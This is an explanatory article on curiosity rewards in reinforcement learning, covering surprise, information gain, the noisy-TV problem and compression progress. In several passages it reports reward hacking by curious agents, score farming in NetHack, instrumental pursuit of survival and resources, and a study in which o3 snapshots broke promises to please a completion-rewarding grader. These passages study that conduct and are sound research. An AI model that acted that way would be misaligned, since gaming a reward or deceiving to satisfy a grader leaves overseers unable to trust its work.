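# Artificial curiosity: rewarding learning agents for information, and whether the drive to know behaves like any other goal

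## How a learning agent can be rewarded for finding things out

Artificial curiosity is a group of machine learning methods that reward an agent for finding things out. The reward can be for surprise, for improvement in the agent's predictions, for information about how the world works, or for control over what happens next. The idea dates from around 1990. In many tasks, an agent trying actions at random hardly ever gets the ordinary reward, and a bonus for learning gives it feedback in the meantime.

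A system that pursues almost any goal hard enough may cut corners, hold on to resources and resist interruption. Whether an epistemic drive, meaning a disposition to seek knowledge for its own sake, is less harmful depends on how far it behaves like any other goal once a system optimizes for it. Answering this requires knowing what a curiosity reward measures and how it affects the agent that receives it.

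### Actions, observations and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. At each step, the agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what has happened so far. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward over the long run. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

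The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an example office robot that collects empty soda cans. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go home and recharge.

Those rewards are extrinsic, meaning they score an outside task. An intrinsic reward is computed from how much the agent learns, how new its experiences are, or how much control it has, whatever the task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that it must depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden facts about the environment.

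*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) treats extrinsic and intrinsic reward as components of a single signal; in a purely curious agent, the extrinsic component is always zero. Such an agent needs a world model, which predicts what it will observe after an action, and a learning algorithm that improves the model. The intrinsic reward measures the improvement, and a separate reinforcement learner uses that reward to learn how to act. Suppose an environment holds red boxes, each containing a new geometric pattern that the model can easily learn, and blue boxes, each containing a generator of white noise. The reinforcement learner then only has to find the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box.

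In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) call a system "curious" only if it predicts how its environment will respond, updates those predictions from what happens, chooses actions by how much it expects them to improve its predictions, and retains what it learns. By this definition, varied behaviour alone does not make a system curious.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts the reward as external to the agent, even when a robot computes it inside its own body, because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. A curiosity reward fits that convention badly because it depends on the state of the world model, and the agent's own actions determine what data the model learns from. The agent cannot simply set its reward to a high number, but it has far more influence over how the reward is measured than the can-collecting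 robot has over the value of a can.

### Surprise and information

Rewarding an agent for finding things out requires a number for how much it found out. Two possible measures, which are easy to confuse, are how unlikely an observation was and how much it changed the agent's beliefs.

Surprisal measures the unlikeliness. If the world model gave an observation x the probability p(x), its surprisal in bits is

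−log₂ p(x).

An event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, an event with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a certainty carries none. Entropy is the surprisal to expect on average, before looking:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

As Murphy (2006), in *Information theory*, works out, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have.

Measuring a change of belief takes two further steps. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis M about the world after seeing x:

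p(M | x) = p(x | M) p(M) / p(x).

Each hypothesis gains or loses credit according to how well it predicted what happened, and the division makes the new probabilities sum to one. The probabilities before the observation are the prior and those after it the posterior. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) then measures how far one distribution, P, departs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(M) log₂ [P(M) / Q(M)].

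Murphy interprets the KL divergence as the extra bits needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value.

Information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) with the posterior as P and the prior as Q. Baldi and Itti (2010), in *Of bits and wows*, propose it as the natural measure of how much information a piece of data holds for an observer. *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2009) contrasts it with surprisal, which measures how improbable the data are. Under information gain, even rare data count as surprising only if they substantially change the observer's beliefs.

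Surprisal differs from information gain. If an agent is certain that a coin is fair, its model gives heads a probability of 1/2, and every toss has a surprisal of 1 bit. The information gain is zero, because no toss changes what the agent believes about the coin.

The agent knows that the second coin has either two heads or two tails, with even odds. It again gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, so the surprisal is again 1 bit. If the coin lands heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 1, and the information gain is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. The agent then predicts every later toss with certainty, so surprisal and information gain are both zero.

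| Coin | Surprisal, first toss | Information, first toss | Surprisal, each later toss | Information, each later toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed, even odds | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

Before the first toss, an agent that looks only at its prediction for that toss cannot tell the two situations apart. They differ in the source of the uncertainty, which can be chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty) or the agent's own ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Learning can remove only the epistemic kind. Belikov writes the split as an identity in which the entropy of the next observation equals the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the hidden facts, plus the information it expects to gain about them. In bits, this gives 1 = 1 + 0 for the fair coin and 1 = 0 + 1 for the trick coin.

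Most real cases mix chance with something the agent can learn. Take a coin that is either fair or two-headed, again with even odds. The agent gives heads a probability of 3/4, so the entropy of its prediction is about 0.81 bits. Of that, 0.5 bits is chance (the average of 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it is two-headed), and the other 0.31 is expected information. Tails would prove the coin is fair and provide 1 bit of information, while heads would provide only 0.08.

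*Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the fair coin example in which darts land uniformly on a board. Each landing point is very improbable, but someone who already knows the darts land uniformly learns nothing from it. In all these examples, though, how much an agent learns depends on what it holds beliefs about. An agent that counts "how this toss landed" among the facts worth knowing gains a full bit from every toss of the fair coin, and Belikov notes that a fair die can generate an information reward forever in this way.

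### Three ways to want information

An agent can want information without a curiosity reward, just as a chemist who tests whether a bridge will hold wants the answer for the sake of the bridge. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) define the value of information as how much more return an ideal agent can expect given what it has learned than it could expect given its initial beliefs. Watching television may teach the agent a great deal, but the information has zero value if none of it helps the agent earn reward. Searching an empty stretch of a maze has positive value because the agent can then search only the rest.

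One example is a caterpillar that has hatched on a weed. Eating there always earns a reward of 21 per step. Crossing to a neighbouring bush subtracts 5 from its reward, and there is a 10% chance that the bush has better food. If the caterpillar discounts the future only lightly, it should go and look, because it can stay if the food is better and return to the weed for good if not. If it discounts the future heavily, it should stay on the weed. It doesn't value the bush for its own sake in either case, and it stops investigating once it knows whether the food is better.

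Engineers add a training bonus, an intrinsic reward on top of the extrinsic one, because common learning algorithms do not work out the value of information for themselves. The bonus only roughly approximates that value, so it can mislead the agent. For example, a bonus for unpredictable observations can leave an agent in front of a television that flips channels at random. Lidayan and colleagues use "reward hacking" for cases where the agent settles on behaviour that maximizes the combined reward at the expense of the extrinsic one. They also prove that some bonuses prevent this. The designer assigns each history h a potential φ(h), such as a measure of how much the agent has learned, and the agent receives a bonus of γφ(new history) − φ(old history) at each step, where γ is the discount factor. Over a lifetime, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs and leave only a starting term that no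 policy can affect. If the potential never falls and has an upper limit, no final policy can gain from the bonus at the expense of the task.

An agent can seek information for its own sake, giving up other things to get it. An agent that calculates the expected information gain of every plan and picks the plan with the highest is designed to do this.

An agent can perform badly if its reward function treats a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a world of three states: a common state worth 0, a middle state worth −1, and a final state worth some large amount M. The agent can reach the final state only through the middle one, and afterwards it returns to the common state for a long wait. Suppose the designers' reward function values the middle state at M/20 because good things follow from it. With M = 100 and a typical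 wait of a hundred steps, this faulty function gives the agent about 1 per step for going round the circuit and 5 per step for staying in the middle state. The agent therefore stays there, and its true score is −1 per step, the worst possible. Information is often like the middle state, although the example is not about curiosity. It is valuable for what it leads to, and an agent can easily go on collecting it.

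### Why a reward need not become a goal

Training an agent on a curiosity reward does not guarantee that it will want what the reward measures. Common policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's network after each batch of attempts so that actions which preceded high reward become more likely, but the network need not receive the reward as an input. *Reward is not the optimization target* uses a pizza example to define a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without eating the pizza to eating the pizza without getting the reward. The essay argues that this kind of training should not be expected to produce such an agent by default. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

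Experiments show that trained agents can acquire goals that the reward never singled out. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a given shape and colour in small mazes, some on one object and most on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and counted which it reached first. Training had not settled these choices, but a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents kept some preference for features of the first object after the second round of training had stopped rewarding them. These are small networks in toy mazes, but the result suggests that an agent's goal is hard to infer from its reward function alone.

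The opposite also sometimes happens, and the system comes to track the scoring process itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined snapshots of OpenAI's language model o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, an automatic grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. Copies of a late snapshot broke it 87% of the time when their documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one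 that uses approval to get something else.

An agent trained with a bonus for information could learn to seek information, the bonus itself, or something that accompanied information in training, such as unopened red boxes. We can tell which it learned only by observing how it behaves in new circumstances.

### Four tests, and three possible differences

What would count as an epistemic drive behaving like a goal? Four tests are useful.

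1. **The agent finds varied means.** Swap the colours in Schmidhuber's example, so that the blue boxes hold the patterns and the red ones the noise. An agent that pursues learning changes over to blue. An agent with a habit of opening red boxes carries on.
2. **It exploits gaps between the measure and what its designers meant.** In the dungeon game NetHack the aim is to fetch an amulet and bring it back to the surface. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how, in a 2021 competition, many agents with high game scores camped in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.
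3. **It seeks survival and resources as means.** Such things are instrumental goals: the agent pursues them because they help with something else. The can-collecting robot earns nothing for recharging, yet recharging can be part of its best policy. Schmidhuber's formula for an agent's total future reward likewise takes in the chance to extend its own lifespan.
4. **It competes with other aims and constraints.** Pay the caterpillar enough for novelty and it will cross to the bush even when the trip is a bad bet. A safety rule that forbids an informative experiment costs a curious agent reward in the same way.

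One reason to expect a drive for knowledge to be unusual is that it may run out. One toss of the trick coin reveals all there is to learn about it, and Wang and colleagues point out that as data accumulate, each new observation changes a Bayesian learner's beliefs less. Belikov expects that an agent can exhaust fixed intrinsic objectives, though it may then cycle among familiar behaviors instead of stopping. But a large enough world could give an agent more to learn for as long as the agent exists.

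Knowledge may also be hard to fake. An agent that forges its own observations can predict them, so it learns nothing from them. It might still cheat by forgetting, since an agent that wiped its memory of the trick coin could be rewarded for learning the same bit again.

Learning agents face a trade-off between exploring, which means trying things to learn about them, and exploiting, which means using what they already know to collect reward. For an agent whose only reward is information, the two coincide, because it collects reward by exploring. It still has to choose between easy discoveries now and larger ones later, and the larger ones may require long preparation during which it learns very little.

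## Rewarding surprise and novelty, and the noisy-TV problem

The simplest curiosity reward is the agent's own prediction error. The agent's world model predicts what an action will lead to, the agent acts, and a larger error earns a larger reward. The model then trains on what happened, so it predicts better in the same situation and the same action earns less. The agent therefore does best to move on to something the model cannot yet predict.

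Jürgen Schmidhuber described this scheme in a 1990 dissertation and a 1991 paper. A second paper from the same year, Schmidhuber (1991), *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes how the original worked. An extra output of the world model learned to predict the size of the model's error. The controller, which chooses the actions, learned sequences of actions that raised this output. Once the model had mastered a situation, the predicted error fell, and the controller got "bored" and went elsewhere.

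Suppose an agent has two buttons. The first always lights a lamp, and the second lights another lamp half the time, at random. The agent's model predicts each outcome, with 1 for lit and 0 for dark, and the reward is the squared error of the prediction. If the model starts by predicting that the first lamp will stay dark, and each round of training halves the gap, the first button earns 1, then 1/4, then 1/16, and never more than 4/3 in total. For the second button, the best possible prediction is 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 whatever the lamp does, so every press earns 1/4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards from pressing it forever add up to 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 25.

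Schmidhuber had seen this flaw by the second paper. In an environment with some randomness, the controller concentrates on whatever is inherently unpredictable and collects reward even though the model cannot improve. He proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead of its prediction error. Most later work still rewarded the error, which is much easier to compute, and looked for ways to keep noise out of it.

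### Predicting only what the agent can affect

Almost everything is hard to predict for an agent that sees through a camera. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. A model that predicts every pixel will always get the leaves wrong, so an agent rewarded for pixel errors will stay curious about them, even though they don't affect anything it does.

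Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts a summary of the image instead. It has three parts:

- An encoder turns each image s into a list of numbers φ(s), called features.
- An inverse model takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them.
- A forward model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁).

The reward is the forward model's squared error, scaled by a constant η:

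r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖².

The encoder learns features that make the inverse model's guesses accurate. Leaves move the same way whether the agent turned left or right, so information about them does not improve the guesses and the encoder can drop it.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only outside reward was 1 point for finding a vest. When the shortest route to the vest took 270 steps, a standard learning algorithm never found it, but the same algorithm with the module reached a perfect score. When the route took 350 steps, the algorithm with the module reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, and a version that predicted raw pixels never did. They then covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise on the 270-step route. The algorithm with the module still scored perfectly, while the pixel version did far worse than it had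 without the noise.

The module relies on the strong assumption that information is worth knowing only if it helps identify the agent's own actions. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include things that can affect the agent but are outside its control, such as a vehicle driven by someone else, but nothing in the inverse model's training guarantees this.

They also trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. on curiosity alone. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, and it got through more than 30% of the first level before reaching a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Using the policy it had learned on the first level, it travelled an average of 319 units on the third. After further curiosity training on the third level, the average fell to about 98. Because the agent could not get past one hard spot and everything before it had become predictable,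 its curiosity reward nearly ran out while most of the level was still unseen, and its policy slowly degenerated.

### Playing without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how well agents could do with this kind of reward alone. They ran agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robotics tasks, a two-player version of Pong, and two 3D mazes. The reward was the forward model's squared error, which amounts to surprisal if the model assumes its errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. They compared four kinds of features: raw pixels, the features of an inverse model, those of a network that learns to compress images, and those of a network with fixed random weights. They used the games' scores only to evaluate the agents.

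Agents with inverse-model features scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Using raw pixels as features worked badly everywhere. In Mario, an agent that gathered experience from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game emulator broke down. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits these games because their designers made them keep showing new things to people who play well. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than a random one.

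Later methods have surpassed these scores. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) credits BYOL-Explore, a method from the same year, with superhuman results on Atari games that are hard to explore. BYOL-Explore also rewards prediction errors, but in features that the agent learns by predicting its own later features. The paper's extension of BYOL-Explore did better still in games that contained randomness.

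The 2018 agents learned to avoid dying, although nobody had rewarded survival. A learning algorithm normally stops adding up reward when a game ends. This can reveal the task to the agent, since an agent that gets 1 point for each step it stays alive will play some games well. Burda and colleagues therefore kept adding up reward through death and into the next game, so that death was only another transition. The agents still avoided it because it sent them back to the beginning, which they had seen many times and could predict. This counts as a modest instrumental goal, but the same reward would have favoured dying if death had led somewhere new.

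### Why unpredictable things keep earning reward

The noisy TV is a thought experiment about an agent that can watch a screen of random static. Even with a perfect model, the agent's average surprisal equals the entropy of the static, which is very large and never falls. With squared error, the average error that remains is the variance, which was 1/4 per press for the random lamp.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, split the expected squared error into three terms:

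error = noise + bias + variance.

The noise comes from chance in the world. The bias comes from a model that could not fit the pattern however much data it had. The variance here means the error that comes from having seen too little data, and it is the only one of the three that a curious agent should seek. But the agent observes only the sum of the three, so it can get stuck on something that isn't random, just as it would on a noisy TV. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple, or a partial view of the world can leave permanent error, as randomness does.

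The effect of noise also depends on where it occurs. If static covers the same part of every image, it adds the same expected reward to every action, though it can drown out the useful part of the signal. If the television stands in one room, the agent earns more by staying there. If the agent holds the remote control, it can produce noise anywhere, at any time.

The remote control also undermines the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. When the agent presses a button, the change in the picture reveals which button it pressed. Features that help to identify actions will therefore tend to represent the screen.

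Burda and colleagues built this test in one of their 3D mazes. The agent received 1 point for reaching the farthest of nine rooms. It never got there without curiosity, but typically learned to get there every time once curiosity was added. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-model and random features, although in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. These agents also had an outside reward, so the result may not hold for agents driven by curiosity alone.

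### Novelty in place of prediction

An agent can avoid predicting the future by collecting reward for novelty instead. The oldest way to do this is to count. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the bonus is

1/n(s) or 1/√n(s),

so the hundredth visit earns 0.01 or 0.1. Counting copes with the random lamp, which has only two states, and both soon become familiar. It fails with camera images, because almost every image is new and has a count of one. Pseudo-counts help by using a model of how common each kind of image is, so that an image the agent has never seen can still have a high count if it resembles familiar ones. Static remains a difficulty, since it never repeats, and Pathak and colleagues warn that agents that count visits can get stuck on it too.

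Random network distillation extends the idea of counting to images. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a neural network f with random weights and never train it. It turns each observation x into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network, f̂, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers, and the agent's reward is the remaining error:

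r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The second network imitates the first well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error works as a measure of novelty. Randomness doesn't add to the error, because the first network always produces the same output for the same observation. Bias should also be small, because the second network can be large enough to copy the first exactly.

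The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must collect keys and get past traps before scoring anything. With this bonus added to the game's own reward, the agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. With a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation instead, and everything else the same, the agent averaged 400 and ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random times, a common precaution called sticky actions. This unintentionally created a noisy-TV problem at the doorway, because the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it across.

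Random network distillation also has limits. The first level of the game has four keys and six doors, and the last two doors stand one behind the other, so the agent must leave easier doors shut to save keys for them. It almost never did, because the bonus for keeping a key was too small to outweigh the reward for opening a nearer door. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the method also depends on a suitable choice of random weights, and its signal disappears once the second network imitates the first well enough everywhere. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed target with random draws from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

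Once the agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it also took risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suspect that it did this because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience. A similar reward kept the agents in the large-scale study alive, so rewarding novelty can make an agent either more or less cautious.

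### Subtracting the noise

Aleatoric mapping agents keep the prediction error and try to remove the part due to chance. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, give the world model two outputs, a prediction μ̂ of the next observation and a prediction Σ̂ of how much that observation will vary. The reward is

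r = ‖sₜ₊₁ − μ̂‖² − η Tr(Σ̂),

where Tr(Σ̂) adds up the predicted variances of all the pixels and η sets how much to subtract. For the random lamp, a trained model predicts 1/2 with a variance of 1/4, so with η = 1 the reward is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

The model must learn the variance from its own errors. For a single pixel, it minimizes

(squared error) ÷ v + λ log v,

where v is the predicted variance. A large v shrinks the first term and raises the second, and the best compromise is v = (average squared error) ÷ λ. With λ = 1, the model learns the true variance. A smaller λ makes it blame more of its errors on chance.

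Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the method against others that researchers had thought safe, giving the agent an extra action that replaced its next view with random content. In a simple grid world, random network distillation explored well until they added this action. Its target is deterministic, but each random picture is a new input that the second network has not yet learned to imitate. An ensemble, which trains several world models and rewards the agent where they disagree, still did well in the grid world with the action added. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, with random photographs as the noise, the ensemble, random network distillation and inverse-model curiosity all got trapped, but the aleatoric agent did not. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the other methods fail when the trap contains very many different states.

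They also found a natural trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives through mazes robbing banks. The banks move at random whenever the car leaves a maze and returns, and dynamite explodes at unpredictable times. An agent with inverse-model curiosity kept driving in and out of mazes, dropping dynamite.

The remedy depends on the model separating random outcomes from those it has not yet learned to predict, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees this. The estimates of variance may be least reliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent needs them most. A regular pattern that is too hard for the model would also look like noise, and the agent would lose its reward for studying it. The results also depend heavily on the value of λ. In the grid world with λ = 0.1, the agent found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it. With λ = 1, the value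 that worked in Mario, it found 85 without the noise and 5 with it. In Mario, λ = 10 took the agent farther than λ = 1 without noise (1,092 units against 616) but less far with it (451 against 715).

A later comparison is less favourable to the method. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, used a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells. In one version they added a control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the percentage of cells each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

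| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| Inverse-model curiosity | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

With noise, the aleatoric agent did only slightly better than inverse-model curiosity, which doesn't account for noise that the agent itself triggers. The aleatoric method's sensitivity to its settings may explain part of this, and Hou and colleagues were promoting a rival method that rewards learning progress. They also found that an aleatoric model needs time to learn which events are random, and that until then it gives different rewards for random and predictable events. They regard robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem.

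### Making sense of chance afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues try to avoid estimating the noise by rewarding the agent only for outcomes that its model cannot explain even in hindsight. Suppose somebody bets that a die will land on six, and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but they can explain it afterwards by working out that the die landed on another number. If they did not know the rules of the game, the loss would still puzzle them.

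After each step, one network looks at what happened and produces a list of numbers z, which stands for the way chance fell. A second network, f, tries to reconstruct the outcome from the previous state x, the action a, and z. The reward has two parts:

r = w ‖xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, aₜ, z)‖² + log [p(z | xₜ, aₜ) / p(z)].

The first part, with weight w, is the error that remains in hindsight. The second measures how far z depends on the state and the action. Without it, the method would be useless, because z could copy the outcome and the error would always be zero. For the random lamp, z can record which way the lamp's coin fell. This fully explains the outcome and doesn't depend on which button the agent pressed, so both parts go to zero. For the reliable lamp, a z that recorded "lit" would appear whenever the agent pressed the first button. The second part would then be above zero, and the agent would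 keep earning reward until its model had learned what the button does.

Jarrett and colleagues added this reward to BYOL-Explore and tested the original and hindsight agents in a small maze with no outside reward. When one action filled the view with random pixels, the original agent chose that action endlessly. Random network distillation also did much worse with the noise. The hindsight agent explored as well as it did without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no outside reward, the original agent made no progress, while the hindsight agent explored most of the rooms. The hindsight agent also did better in most of the ten hardest exploration games on Atari, though with only one run of each.

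They prove that, with a large enough w, this reward is never smaller than the KL divergence between the real world and the agent's model, and that it falls to zero once the model is right. The proof that it falls to zero assumes that the networks can represent the world exactly. Otherwise, some error can remain and keep producing reward, as with any other noisy TV. In practice, another network has to estimate how much z depends on the state and the action. This estimate becomes exact with ideal training on very large batches, but otherwise it tends to be too low, so the agent may get too little reward for something it has yet to learn.

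### Whether the trapped agent is malfunctioning

An agent that stays in front of the television is usually doing what its reward function favours. The random lamp is worth 25 to the agent and the reliable one at most 4/3, so walking away from the random lamp would reduce its reward. The designer made the mistake by choosing prediction error as a measure of learning. When there is also an outside task, this behaviour is reward hacking as Lidayan and colleagues define it, and it meets the second test of whether an epistemic drive behaves like a goal, because the agent exploits a gap between the measure and what its designers meant it to measure.

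Other stuck agents really are failing. The Mario agent at its hard spot on the third level was earning almost nothing, and a better policy would have taken it to new places and earned it more reward. An agent that uses random network distillation in front of the television is a mixed case. Its reward would end if it learned to imitate the random network perfectly, so it keeps earning reward only because it learns slowly.

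None of this settles whether such an agent seeks unpredictability or only has a habit of pressing one button. Moving the noise to another button would distinguish the two, a test similar to swapping the colours of Schmidhuber's boxes.

Results from Bank Heist suggest that a curious agent can ignore a game's main task even when noise no longer distracts it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained five agents on the game with the aleatoric reward computed on pixels. Four explored well and one stopped exploring. The successful agents discovered that the police do not chase a car that robs no banks, so they left the banks alone, although robbing them is the aim of the game, and drove around the mazes undisturbed. Some of their games were still going when the training run ended.

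## Rewarding improvement: learning progress and compression progress

In his second 1991 paper, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. If a model's error on an observation is e(old) before it learns and e(new) afterwards, the reward is

r = e(old) − e(new).

On the reliable lamp, the error falls from 1 to 1/4 and then to 1/16, so the agent earns 3/4, then 3/16, and never more than 1 in total. On the random lamp, a model that predicts 1/2 has an average error of 1/4 both before and after training, so the average reward is zero. The agent therefore has no reason to stay with something it already predicts perfectly or will never predict better.

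If the model gives probabilities, surprisal can serve as the error, and the reward for an observation x is

r = log₂ p_new(x) − log₂ p_old(x).

This is learning progress, measured in bits. The agent earns 1 bit for the first toss of the trick coin and nothing for tossing a coin it knows to be fair.

A random source can still give the agent a little reward at first. Suppose a model wrongly gives heads a probability of 0.9 on a fair coin. Its average surprisal is 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for the best possible model, so the agent can gain 0.74 bits of reward by correcting the mistake. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) prove more generally that total progress on fixed test data cannot exceed the starting average surprisal minus the entropy of the source.

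The average matters because an agent sees only individual outcomes, and training on an outcome usually raises the model's probability for it, even if it happened by chance. Suppose a model of the fair coin moves its probability a fifth of the way towards whatever just happened. After heads, the probability of heads goes from 0.5 to 0.6, and an agent that scores the old and new models on that same toss earns log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.5) = 0.26 bits. If tails comes next, the probability of tails goes from 0.4 to 0.52 and the agent earns 0.38 bits, and it can keep earning reward this way forever without learning anything.

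The 1991 system had some protection against this. According to *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), a separate network learned to predict the world model's long-term changes. Noise caused short-term changes in the model but little lasting change, and the second network could learn that.

### The same history, compressed twice

A more thorough answer is to test both versions of the model on everything the agent has ever seen. *Driven by Compression Progress* describes an agent that stores its whole history of actions and observations, keeps trying to compress it, and receives a reward equal to the number of bits it saves. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, writes the reward as

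r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h),

where C(p, h) is the cost in bits of encoding the history h with the compression program p. The history is the same in both terms and includes the latest observation.

Any model that predicts can compress data by giving short codes to events to which it assigns high probability. Schmidhuber also counts the bits needed to describe the model, because otherwise a model could score perfectly by memorizing the history. For example, an agent might store 1,000 binary observations and then discover that they repeat a block of ten. It then needs only 10 bits for the block and perhaps 50 for the rule, so its reward is the saving of about 940 bits.

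A fair coin no longer produces reward. Encoding a history of 100 tosses, half of them heads, takes 100 bits with a model that gives heads a probability of 0.5. Changing that probability to 0.6 increases the total to about 102.9 bits, so the update that produced a reward of 0.26 bits on one toss now produces a penalty of 2.9 bits.

*Driven by Compression Progress* gives two extreme cases. An agent that sits in the dark soon has a perfectly compressible history, and one that watches white noise has an incompressible one, so neither agent can learn to compress its history further. What counts as noise also depends on the learner. A short program can compute the digits of π, but they look random to a program that only gathers statistics. An agent that can't find the short program will treat the digits as noise.

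The method takes a lot of computation, because the history keeps growing and each test has to go through all of it. The reward may also arrive long after the action that led to the discovery, which makes it hard for the agent to learn which action to repeat. Schmidhuber suggests running some of the tests during "sleep" phases, and notes that the systems built up to 2010 used only parts of the history.

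### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber applies this principle to beauty, science, music and humor. In his account, something is more beautiful the more briefly an observer can describe it, given what they already know, and more interesting the faster that description is getting shorter. A discovery is an unusually large reduction in description length. Newton's law of gravity, for example, shortens the description of a great many falling apples, and general relativity accounts for deviations that Newton's law left unexplained. The best song to play next has a new pattern that you can soon pick up, unlike one you have just heard ten times or one in a completely unfamiliar style. A joke combines familiar ideas so that they take fewer bits to describe together than they did separately.

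The formalism best supports the claim about science, because a law and the data it covers both have a length in bits, at least in principle, and a law that predicts better allows the data to be encoded in fewer bits. The formalism also explains why interest should fade and differ between people. For example, listeners who have studied twelve-tone music tend to appreciate Schönberg more.

The claim about art is much weaker because the paper gives no count of the bits that a painting or a melody saves. The claim is also hard to test because, according to Schmidhuber, observers may feel the progress without knowing which of their memories became easier to compress. As an account of jokes, the formula does not explain why people laugh at jokes but not at good proofs, which also compress familiar ideas in an unexpected way.

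Schmidhuber calls the claim about art a postulate and proposes experiments in which people rate their enjoyment while their predictions improve. The general idea has some support from Ten and colleagues, who found in 2021 that people monitor their learning progress as they explore. Hou and colleagues based their method on this finding. But the finding does not show that learning progress is what people enjoy in a song.

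Looks doubts that people would maximize compression progress even if they enjoyed it. People tend to value a reward r that is t steps away at roughly r/(1 + t), which gives immediate rewards disproportionate weight. Someone looking at a complex sculpture would take the quick insights first, even if exploring it more slowly would reveal more in total. Looks suggests that people therefore prefer works that control how fast the insights come.

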